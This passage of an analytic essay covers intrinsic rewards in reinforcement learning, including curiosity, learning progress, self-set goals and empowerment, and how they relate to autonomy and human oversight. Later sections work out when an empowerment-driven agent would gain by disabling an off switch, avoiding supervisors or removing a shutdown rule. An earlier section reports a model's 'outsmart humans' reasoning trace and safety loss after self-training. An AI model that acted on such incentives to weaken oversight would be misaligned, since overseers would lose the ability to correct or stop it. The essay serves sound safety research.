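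Researchers at OpenAI and several universities had met this problem in one of the largest early tests of curiosity, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, curious agents trained with one of the methods outscored agents that acted at random. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks creates more complicated patterns of bricks, so an agent looking for something new also scores points. The researchers suggest that game designers already arrange their games to lead players toward new things. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents could do worse than random ones. The researchers also put a TV that the agent could control in a maze, and warned that an agent that creates randomness itself can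 earn rewards without making any progress.

Hou and colleagues tried to fix this with learning progress. Their agent earns the drop in its prediction error since its model's last update:

$$r^i_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\right] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the squared error. A separate network, trained on past errors, estimates the old model's average error. The average matters because a single comparison with the old model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. At the flickering lamp, the expected error is the same before and after the update, so the agent gets no reward. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

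In one test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 steps. With a rival method meant to subtract the noise, the reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two cases before then. Another method, which rewards observations unlike those the agent remembers, kept giving more reward for the random digits than for the predictable picture.

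The drawback appears in *Mountain Car*, a small driving task. Hou and colleagues measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, with and without an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
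| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress explored less than two of the alternatives did in the clean version, but the most in the noisy one. Its lead over model disagreement is small compared with the variation between the five runs, so the evidence that it beats every alternative is weak. The collapse of the method in the last row is much larger than that lead. This method measures prediction error only on the aspects of a scene that help to identify the agent's own action, which should filter out noise the agent doesn't cause, such as a TV that somebody else is watching. Here the agent caused the noise, so it probably got through the filter. Random network distillation also did worse, because its reward would soon fade for a lamp with two states, but the random numbers kept producing new readings.

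A curiosity reward can return after it fades. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress reward declined as the agent had less left to learn in the rooms it knew, then jumped after about 20 million steps when it reached a new region. Rewards for information gain and learning progress run out for each thing learned, but in a large or changing world the agent may always find something else to learn. Some novelty bonuses return even without a new discovery, because the agent's memory is wiped at the start of every episode and the same room counts as new each time.

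*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares the agent stuck in front of noise with an empowerment-driven agent stuck on a toy, such as a switch with many settings. Belikov suspects that no change to the agent's reward will solve these problems, and proposes giving agents limited energy so that they have to leave the toy to recharge. That looks too pessimistic about noise, where rewards for learning progress and information gain help a good deal. But a designer can still choose to reward control, and a good toy provides control for as long as it works.

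### Getting better at goals

Competence rewards apply the same ideas to what an agent can do. Suppose a robot arm has three goals: touch a ball beside it, open a stiff drawer, and touch a shelf that is out of reach. It tries each goal, practices, and tries again.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 95% | 95% | 95 | 5 | 0 |
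| Drawer | 20% | 45% | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Shelf | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a robot arm can always touch a ball, can never reach a shelf, and is learning to open a drawer. If it were rewarded for its success rate, it would keep touching the ball. If it were rewarded for its failure rate, it would keep reaching for the shelf, much as a surprise-seeking agent keeps watching static. A reward for learning progress, which is the recent success rate minus the earlier one, leads it to practice the drawer, because that is the only task where it is improving. This reward falls to zero once the arm can open the drawer nearly every time. If the arm starts at a 20% success rate, it can earn at most 80 points from the drawer. A reward for success rate has no such limit, because it continues after the arm has mastered the task.

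The arm still has to try the other goals occasionally to detect changes, such as a shelf that has been moved closer or a longer reach learned from practice with the drawer. Some systems use the absolute change in success rate, so that forgetting a skill also sends the agent back to practice. This makes them sensitive to chance. If a goal succeeds half the time by luck, and the arm measures its success rate over 20 attempts before practice and 20 after, the two rates will differ by 15 percentage points or more about 43% of the time. The agent treats that difference as progress, so random outcomes can attract it just as they do in the noisy TV problem.

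An agent can also choose its own goals. Researchers call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In the usual procedure, called intrinsically motivated goal exploration, the agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, records what happened, updates its estimate of how fast it is improving, and uses that estimate to pick the next goal. The policy takes the goal as an extra input, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. Aubret and colleagues note that any state can serve as a goal, such as any position in a maze.

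With so many goals, most attempts fail. Hindsight experience replay, a technique from 2017, turns these failures into useful training examples. If the arm aims for the drawer and hits the ball, the training program stores a second copy of the attempt with "touch the ball" as its goal, which counts as a success. The program only needs a rule for checking whether a state satisfies a goal.

Even when an agent sets its own goals, its designer normally decides which goals are possible, just as a designer chooses the variables that count toward empowerment. For example, a robot arm whose possible goals are positions of a ball can't set itself the goal of locking the laboratory door. The limits are much looser when the goals are sentences or programs.

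### Discovering skills

Skill discovery doesn't need goals at all. The best-known method, "Diversity Is All You Need" (2018), gives the agent a random label at the start of each attempt, and trains another network to guess the label from the states the agent reaches. Belikov describes the general form of the reward as

$$r = \log_2 q(u \mid s_0, s_H) - \log_2 p(u)$$

where $u$ is the label, $p(u)$ is the chance of drawing it, and $q$ is the probability that the guesser gives to the right label after seeing the first and last states. With four equally likely labels, a perfect guess earns $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac14$, or 2 bits. If the agent does the same thing whatever its label, the guesser can do no better than one in four and the reward is 0. To earn more, the agent has to turn the labels into four recognizably different behaviors. In simulation, the 2018 method produced walking and jumping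 without any reward for either.

This is the same quantity as empowerment, with learned skills in place of fixed action sequences, and the Crafter agents described earlier used a version of it in 2026. The agent keeps earning its 2 bits as long as the skills remain distinct, even without further learning. As with empowerment, the skills don't have to be useful, so four ways of twitching a finger can earn as much as four routes across a building.

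### Language models that set their own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used self-set goals to train language models to reason. One model both wrote programming puzzles and solved them. Each puzzle hides a program, its input or its output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples. Ordinary Python software runs the programs and checks the answers, so training needs no human-written problems. The process started with a single program that returns its input.

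In its role as solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the robot arm's recent success rates, the ball would earn 0.05, the drawer 0.55 and the shelf 0. The proposer would choose the drawer, as an agent seeking learning progress would. The formula gives more for harder tasks until every attempt fails, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. If the solver makes eight attempts, a puzzle it solves once earns 0.875 and one it solves four times earns 0.5.

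The formula also measures difficulty at one moment, not improvement. A program might scramble its input thoroughly and return one of five letters. A solver that can only guess will be right about 20% of the time, so the puzzle earns a reward of about 0.8 however long the model practices. The training program rejects random programs by running each one twice and comparing the outputs. This removes the obvious noisy TV, but a scrambler passes because it gives the same output both times.

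The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained for coding, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and math tests. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its math average rose by 15.2 points, although all its puzzles were about code. Rewarding the proposer for its choice of tasks contributed little to these gains. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when the researchers trained it only as a solver and prompted it for new puzzles.

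### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and saw several worrying passages in its reasoning, which they named the "uh-oh moment". In one they print, from step 132 of training, the model wrote a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would be extremely hard to work out. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the model added that this was "for the brains behind the future".

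Most of the passage restates the assignment, and the plan it describes is to write a puzzle. The instructions for proposing puzzles call for a program that demands deep reasoning, describe it as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and list difficulty of prediction among the criteria. "Outsmart" is a strange word for this, but the vast amount of human writing the model learned from contains many such boasts. The reward depended on the puzzle and the format of the response, not on the boast.

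Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such passages appeared, or whether Llama produced them before this training. They reasonably treat the passage as a reason for oversight and further research, but one trace is very weak evidence that a competence reward creates a wish to defeat people. A useful test would count such passages with and without the proposer's reward, and check whether the model behaves differently when people take over choosing the puzzles.

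There is better evidence that this kind of training can make a model less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models, built on Alibaba's open Qwen models, before and after self-training. All four became less safe on every test they took. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Its refusal rate on a test of requests for risky code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

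The cause doesn't seem to be a drive for autonomy. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the coding model's puzzles and solutions. They then used the correctly solved puzzles for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers and isn't rewarded for choosing or solving anything. The HarmBench score fell further, to 52.25%. Other researchers had already found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. A model that refuses less is also doing more of what its users ask, so the lower score is not good evidence of independence. Shao and colleagues did not test the Llama model behind the "uh-oh" passage, so their results don't establish what produced it.

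### Curiosity bonuses in reasoning training

Other researchers keep human-chosen problems and add a bonus for unusual reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make a model repeat the approaches that already work, and its progress can stall. With the bonus, the model explores its own possible answers, but because it writes the text that is scored for surprise, it can earn the bonus simply by writing something odd.

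The designers know this. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that it considered unlikely, and warns that without limits the model might learn to write surprising but poor ones. It therefore uses the smaller of two numbers as the bonus:

$$\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the answer, $B$ measures the model's surprise, $\alpha$ rescales it, and $\kappa$ sets the cap. If a correct answer earns 1 and $\kappa$ is 4, surprise can add at most 0.25. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning consistently, without checking its answers against known ones. It adds a curiosity reward for less expected reasoning steps, with a penalty that keeps a few very rare words from dominating it.

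*Count Counts* (2025) adapts visit counts, and its bonus grows more slowly than the length of the reasoning. A chain of 100 equally uncertain steps receives a bonus of 10, the square root of 100, instead of the 100 it would receive at 1 per step. The method also ignores isolated spikes of novelty and scales the bonus down to keep it from outweighing the reward for correct answers. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), the bonus depends on the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, so it shrinks as the model grows more confident, without needing a schedule.

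These bonuses are far from a lasting drive, because each one supplements another reward, usually for correct answers, and none rewards the model for influence over anything outside its text. They do show that engineers limit curiosity for the sake of performance, even before anyone raises safety concerns.

### Whose goals, and who chooses them

An important difference between the formulas called "competence rewards" is what happens when people take over choosing the goals. For example, a teacher might tell the robot arm to practice with the drawer.

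If the arm is rewarded for learning progress on assigned goals, it gets its 25 points and has no incentive to choose the goals itself. An arm that normally sets its own goals may also lose no reward when a teacher assigns them, provided that the program counts progress on whatever goal the arm is pursuing. It would lose reward only if the teacher chose badly and sent it back to the ball. But if the program counts only goals that the arm chose, the arm gets no points for the same practice on the same drawer when the teacher assigns it.

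A reward for the act of choosing is also different. Suppose the arm earns a point each time it selects a goal, whatever the result. It could select the shelf every time, never touch it, and keep earning points without learning anything. Whenever the teacher assigns a goal, the arm loses the point it would have earned by choosing, however wise the assignment, and this loss never shrinks over time.

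Absolute Zero is a limited example of this. The proposer earns its reward only for puzzles that it wrote and that are neither trivial nor impossible, so the model would lose that reward if people supplied all the puzzles. But the training program always prompts the model for new puzzles, and nothing the model writes can change that. An agent with influence over who sets its tasks could protect that source of reward.

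## Autonomy, freedom of choice and control

"Autonomy" has several meanings, and only some kinds of autonomy conflict with human oversight. An agent may seem to have a drive for autonomy if it protects its power to choose its own tasks, but a reward for one kind of autonomy may give an agent no reason to seek another.

### Willingness, independence and one's own goals

In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, which is different from being independent of other people. A patient who needs a nurse's arm to walk may still walk willingly. A man hiding alone in the woods from his creditors is independent, but he may hate living there.

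Political philosophers draw a related distinction between negative and positive liberty, which Isaiah Berlin made famous in 1958. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, usually ones that other people create. Positive liberty is control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a smoker driving to a tobacco shop. Nobody blocks the road, so she has negative liberty. But she lacks positive liberty, because a craving she would rather not have compels her to drive there and will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about.

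A driver's empowerment is the same whether or not she has a craving, because it depends on where she could drive, not on what she wants. This is sometimes an advantage, because an agent rewarded for empowerment can't raise its score by learning to like its confinement. If freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, a slave could become free by wanting less.

Setting one's own goals is another kind of autonomy. The philosopher John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on how a person's desires formed, whatever their content, so even an obedient person can be autonomous. For example, a woman who follows a strict religious tradition is free if she rationally weighed other reasonable options that she knew were open to her, but not if others indoctrinated or deceived her. This standard is hard to apply to an artificial agent because a designer wrote the reward that shaped all its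 goals, although evolution shaped people's goals in a similar way.

An obedient worker may have the keys to a company's vehicles and access to its bank account, but do only what the manager orders. This worker sets no goals but has very high empowerment, because empowerment doesn't depend on how the worker usually behaves.

If the company locked the vehicles, the worker's empowerment would fall, even if the manager never wanted anyone to drive them. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to resist locks. It has a reason to resist an order only if following it would leave the agent with fewer options.

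### Counting options

Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice by comparing sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

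Together, these assumptions imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. A train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone. Adding a red car to both leaves them equal, so a train and a red car offer as much freedom as a blue car and a red car. Repeating this step shows that swapping one option for another never changes the amount of freedom. The second assumption then implies that larger sets offer more freedom.

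In a world without noise, empowerment gives the same ranking as counting options, because it depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. The objections to counting options therefore apply to empowerment too.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule "naive". A train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in color. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (Van Hees, 2004) reviews several attempts to account for such differences. One measures how far apart the two most different options are. By this measure, people who may express only the most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Another groups similar options and counts the groups but ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much choice as a blue train and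 a glass of red wine.

Van Hees tried to measure freedom of choice using the distances between options, and ran into contradictions. Suppose the options are vacations of one, two, three and four weeks. The distance from a vacation to a set is its distance from the set's nearest member. If two sets offer equal freedom and a new option is added to both, it adds more freedom to the set it is farther from. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, unless the new option is closer to it than to the other set.

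The one-week and four-week vacations offer equal freedom, since each alone offers no choice. The three-week vacation is farther from the one-week vacation than from the four-week one, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. The two-week vacation is equally far from both pairs, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week vacation before the three-week one puts {2, 3, 4} ahead. Van Hees points to other theories of diversity that start from different assumptions and avoid such contradictions. A designer who wanted empowerment to reward meaningful variety would have to choose among these theories.

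Another objection is that the counting rule ignores what people want. The economist Amartya Sen argued that freedom of choice depends partly on preferences. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but not how much of it a person has.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains why unused options might still be valuable, using the example of Jill, a graduate choosing a career. Being able to become a teacher adds nothing to the career she ends up with if she is certain to prefer civil engineering, but it is useful if she might change her mind. Foster notes that one way of valuing options under such uncertainty can reduce to counting them if every possible order of preference is equally likely.

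An agent that knew nothing about its future goals would have an instrumental reason to keep as many options open as possible, while an agent with a narrow, known task would need far fewer. An agent rewarded for empowerment tries to keep as many as possible in either case, which makes its motive a drive for control.

Foster also distinguishes opportunities from a fair process of choice. Jill's society might remove engineering from her options, an official might choose for her, or a village chief might pressure her into wanting to teach. Empowerment would fall in the first two cases but stay the same in the third, provided she could still choose engineering.

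If an overseer retrains an agent to want something else without changing its abilities, an agent that cares only about its present empowerment loses nothing. But an agent maximizing its total empowerment over the long run would lose some if its new goals later led it to give up options.

A person can have many options but little liberty. Suppose a prisoner with a well-stocked workshop could make any of 1,000 distinguishable objects by evening, which gives him 9.97 bits of empowerment. A free man with no money could walk to any of 100 places, which gives him 6.64 bits. The prisoner has more empowerment, even though guards control nearly everything else about his life. Over a year, the free man might have more, since he could find work, money and a workshop of his own. If only location counted, the prisoner would have almost no empowerment. Whether a reward for empowerment would motivate an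 agent to leave such a prison therefore depends on the agent's time horizon and on which outcomes count.

### The off switch that nobody presses

Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom were the absence of interference, those slaves would have a good deal of freedom, and a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer over time.

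Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of the republican view, rejects both conclusions. He holds that people are free when nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". He calls the opposite condition domination, which continues even if the master becomes kinder.

Suppose an overseer has an off switch for an artificial agent but will never press it, whatever the agent does. Pettit would call the same power over a person domination if it were arbitrary. The switch does not change the agent's empowerment, because every sequence of actions leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities as it would without the switch. Empowerment therefore does not measure domination as such, and an agent rewarded for empowerment gains nothing by disabling this switch.

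The case depends on the overseer never pressing the switch, whatever the agent does. If certain actions would make the overseer press it, those actions would all lead to shutdown. The agent would then have fewer distinct outcomes available and less empowerment, even if it never took those actions. If the overseer pressed the switch at random with a 10% chance, the agent would also lose about a tenth of its empowerment, measured in bits. A real agent could rarely be certain that its overseer would never use the switch, so the switch would probably lower its estimate of its own empowerment a little.

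Empowerment calculations cover everything the agent might do but take the overseer's behavior as given. A measure of domination would also have to cover everything the overseer might do. It could, for instance, use the agent's lowest empowerment across all of the overseer's possible choices, which would be 0 bits for any agent with a working off switch. The switch also gives the overseer at least 1 bit of empowerment, even if no one ever presses it, because the overseer can either stop the machine or keep it running.

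Some philosophers doubt that domination differs from likely interference. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that being in someone's power makes a person less free because it makes interference more likely. Republicans answer that freedom requires interference to be impossible, not merely unlikely. On their view, a wife is dominated if her society lets husbands control their wives, even if her own husband never would. But this standard is very demanding, since a stranger could always stab someone in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty calls the dispute unresolved. An agent trained on empowerment would behave in line with Carter and Kramer's view, since only the probability of interference affects its reward.

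A drive to avoid domination would not necessarily oppose all oversight, because Pettit objects only to arbitrary power. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her pleas, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the key.

Republican theorists disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. On one view, power is non-arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. An agent that wanted only this could accept an off switch governed by published rules. On the other view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. An agent that wanted this would seek a share of control over its overseers, which is a much more dangerous aim.

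### Measuring self-determination

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a measure of autonomy itself in *Autonomy* (2008). They ask how much a system's present state reveals about its next state, beyond what the history of its environment already reveals. If $M_t$ is the system's state at step $t$ and $E$ is that history, the measure is

$$I(M_{t+1}; M_t \mid E) = H(M_{t+1} \mid E) - H(M_{t+1} \mid M_t, E)$$

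The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the system's next state for someone who knows only the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls it "non-heteronomy", meaning that the environment does not determine what the system does. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the system's present state is also known. The score is high when the environment alone leaves the next state uncertain and knowing the system's present state removes most of that uncertainty, which means that the system largely determines itself.

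| System | First term (bits) | Second term (bits) | Autonomy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that copies a randomly flipped wall switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Device that tosses a fair coin at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-position clock sealed in a drawer, starting position unknown | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The coin-tossing device scores 0 because randomness isn't self-determination. The clock scores 2 bits, although its empowerment is 0 because it has no influence on anything outside the drawer. Self-determination in this sense is therefore quite different from control.

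The measure can give misleading results for systems that influence their environment. Suppose the clock projects its position onto a wall. Someone who watches the wall can predict the clock's next position, so the formula gives 0, as if the wall were driving the clock. When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use $I(M_{t+1}; M_t)$, which gives 2 bits again. When the influence runs both ways, it is impossible to tell from the observed patterns alone which side caused them. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for systems whose internal connections are known.

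Some cases remain ambiguous even then. Suppose a machine has two settings and switches between them whenever a supervisor's light is on. The light is on half the time, at random. Neither the light nor the current setting alone predicts the next setting, but together they determine it. The formula that includes the environment gives the machine 1 bit of autonomy, although it obeys every signal, and the simpler formula gives it none.

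Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use both formulas to find where an organism ends and its environment begins. They prove that neither score can fall when the system's boundary widens, so a biologist can keep widening the boundary until the score stops rising. Either formula would be a risky reward for a machine that could change its own boundary, because absorbing more of its surroundings could never lower the reward and might often raise it.

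### Being open to influence

Oversight also depends on whether people can influence the agent. Plasticity, which Abel and colleagues pair with empowerment, measures this influence. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and neither does one whose actions depend only on its own earlier actions. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, each is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

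The tension between an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment follows from a conservation law that James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 and that Abel and colleagues extended to any two stretches of time. For a whole exchange of $n$ steps,

$$I(A_{1:n}; S_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) + I(S_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n})$$

The left side is all the information that the actions $A$ and observations $S$ share. The first term on the right is the influence of actions on observations. The second is the influence of earlier observations on later actions, which is plasticity.

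Suppose an agent has two possible actions and watches a lamp with two states for ten steps. If the agent acts at random and the lamp copies it, 10 bits flow from the agent to the lamp and none flow back. If the lamp flickers at random and the agent copies its last state, only 9 bits flow to the agent, because it takes its first action before seeing the lamp, and none flow to the lamp. The two flows can't total more than 10 bits, because ten choices between two options can't carry more information than that.

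Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing. The lever gives more control in each room further right, until it controls the light completely in the last one. A mouse that wants influence goes right. But if the odds governing the random lights slowly change, a mouse that stays on the right will never find out. A reward for information gain would draw it back to the left for as long as there was something to learn.

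The limit applies to the influence an agent actually exerts, not to the influence it could have exerted by behaving differently. The obedient worker has a lot of unused empowerment while following orders. The result therefore doesn't show that having many options makes an agent hard to correct.

Abel and colleagues mention safe agent design only as future work, so any conclusion about correcting AI is an inference from their result. People can correct an agent by instruction only if their signals can change its actions, which means they need some empowerment over it. They would have none over an agent that used all its actions and observations to exert influence.

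In practice, this trade-off probably does little to limit correction. A stop signal needs only 1 bit, and an agent working on a computer may exchange millions of bits with its environment in a day. The trade-off also applies only within a single period, so an agent could take instructions in the morning and exert influence in the afternoon.

Plasticity is also a poor measure of correctability on its own. An agent that does the opposite of every instruction can have as much plasticity as one that obeys, and so can an agent that any stranger could redirect. An off switch that cuts the power works even on an agent with no plasticity.

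If plasticity is measured only in an environment where the overseer never sends a stop signal, it does not include the agent's readiness to stop. But Abel and colleagues also define plasticity as the highest value over a chosen set of environments. If the overseer sometimes sends the signal in one of them, the measure can include that readiness. An engineer could therefore test whether an agent would respond to a correction that its overseer has never needed to make.

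### The autonomy that each reward encourages

None of the intrinsic rewards described so far directly rewards willingness, independence or freedom from unused power. Some reward other kinds of autonomy.

| Intrinsic reward | Kind of autonomy it directly rewards |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Having many distinguishable options |
| Skill discovery | Having options the agent has learned to use |
| Maximum occupancy | Acting in varied ways |
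| Surprise, novelty or information gain | None |
| Learning progress on any goal | None |
| Learning progress only on self-chosen goals | Setting one's own goals, when this leads to progress |
| Reward for the act of choosing a goal | Setting one's own goals, whatever the result |

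## The argument that maximizing future options is seeking autonomy

An agent rewarded for empowerment loses reward whenever someone closes off its options. The argument that it will therefore try to escape oversight has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on how many options it has.
2. Oversight leaves it with fewer.
3. The agent can foresee this, or learn it from experience, and can do something about it.
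4. Nothing else in its reward outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true, training favors behavior that weakens oversight, even if the agent has no task that oversight could interrupt. The conclusion applies only to autonomy in the sense of having many distinguishable options. Each premise can also be false, and engineers have some control over whether it is.

### Ways to earn more empowerment

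An agent can't raise the empowerment of its current state by behaving differently there. Belikov notes that "empowerment maximization" therefore covers two things: using all the options a state offers, and going to states that offer more. In practice the reward is usually an estimate, made by a network that guesses the agent's actions from their results. The quantities are related as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;\le\; I_\pi(A; S' \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

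Here $r$ is the estimated reward, $I_\pi$ is the information that the agent's actual actions carry, and $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the empowerment of the state.

The agent at the dead end of a corridor has five actions and a horizon of two steps. If it picks action sequences at random and the guessing network is untrained, its reward is 0 bits. Training the network raises the reward to 1.08 bits. If the agent then favors sequences that take it to rarely reached cells, it gets 1.58 bits, the maximum at the dead end. It has to move to the open floor to get 3.70 bits.

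Only this last improvement gives the agent a reason to change its situation, and the argument about escaping oversight depends on this improvement. An engineer could subtract $\mathcal{E}(s)$ from the reward. The new reward would still encourage the agent to use its options but would give it no reason to look for a state with more of them.

### What oversight costs

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with a different result, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment over one step. A supervisor then blocks the agent at random a quarter of the time, and a light shows when this happens. Three-quarters of the time the result reveals the action completely, and otherwise it reveals nothing, so the agent's empowerment falls to $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits.

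Hidden intervention reduces empowerment more. If the supervisor secretly replaces a random quarter of the agent's actions with a random choice among the four available, the agent can't tell which results are its own, and its empowerment falls to 1.01 bits. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) presents empowerment as a motive for avoiding unpredictable agents. By that reasoning, the agent would have a motive to avoid a supervisor whose vetoes look random to it.

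A predictable veto can leave an agent's empowerment unchanged. Suppose the supervisor always blocks the fourth action, and the agent receives an error message when it tries. The four actions still have four different results, so the agent's empowerment is still 2 bits. It would fall only if a refusal looked the same as the result of another action, because three distinct results give 1.58 bits.

A shutdown action can lower an agent's empowerment over a longer horizon. Suppose the agent has four actions and the world keeps a record of every step, so that each sequence of ten actions leads to a different result. The agent then has $\log_2 4^{10}$, or 20, bits of empowerment. If the fourth action shuts it down permanently, the $3^{10}$ sequences that avoid that action still lead to different results, but all the others end in the same state. That leaves $\log_2(3^{10}+1)$, or 15.85, bits. Over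 a single step, shutdown doesn't reduce empowerment, because being off is a fourth distinct result.

| Oversight | One step (bits) | Ten steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 |
| Random veto a quarter of the time, visible | 1.5 | 15 |
| Random replacement a quarter of the time, hidden | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| Fourth action always blocked, with an error message | 2 | 20 |
| Fourth action causes permanent shutdown | 2 | 15.85 |

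*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also states that maximizing empowerment over a short period usually leads to different actions from maximizing it over a long one.

The shutdown rule also gives the agent a strong reason to obey. After a permitted first action, the agent has about 14 bits of empowerment over the remaining nine steps, and after the forbidden one it has none. The reward therefore favors following the rule if the agent can't remove it. But if the agent can safely remove the rule, it gains about 4 bits over ten steps by doing so, and the same reward favors removal.

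Overseers can also add options. If a supervisor blocks a random quarter of the agent's actions but gives it access to eight actions instead of four, the agent has $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$ bits, more than the 2 bits it would have alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a reason to escape only if oversight removes more options than it adds.

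### Foreseeing the loss

An incentive affects behavior only if the agent can discover it. The block-world agents in Salge and colleagues (2014) could bridge lava without planning ahead because each step increased their options. Disabling a monitor might take several steps that bring no new options until the last one succeeds, so an agent that follows only immediate gains might not start.

An agent trained on its total empowerment over time doesn't need every step to increase its empowerment. But if it learns by trial and error, it has to weaken oversight at least once, perhaps by accident, before training can reinforce that behavior. An agent that plans with a good model of the world could predict the benefit of weakening oversight without having done it before.

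*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes such a planner, a "self-preserving agent" with simulated bodily states. It can get stuck permanently in one of these states, as if dead, if it doesn't carry out plans to prevent this. The agent predicts where each plan would leave it, calculates how much its empowerment would change, and chooses the goals that bring the largest gain, all without a reward signal. Ringstrom says it will "seek freedom" and avoid death-states before they threaten it. The premise about reward should therefore be broader, because an agent that selects its goals by counting options has the same incentive even if nothing in its program is called "reward".

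Later work by Ringstrom and Paul Schrater offers a way to limit such a planner. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, their example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying on the way. The planner finds the highest probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \left[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, \kappa(x') \right]$$

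Here $f_g$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ achieves the goal, $f_c$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint, and $P$ is the probability of each next state $x'$. Both terms contain $f_c$, so an action that is certain to break a constraint contributes nothing, whatever it would lead to.

Ringstrom and Schrater don't apply this to off switches, but a designer could do so by making it a constraint violation to disable the switch. Any plan that included disabling it would then count as infeasible, however many options the plan led to. Such a constraint would be hard to write because it would have to cover every way of disabling the switch, including persuading someone else to do it.

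### What could outweigh the gain

The title of Klyubin and colleagues' paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, includes the last premise, that all else is equal. That premise no longer holds once an agent also has a task reward or a penalty for tampering.

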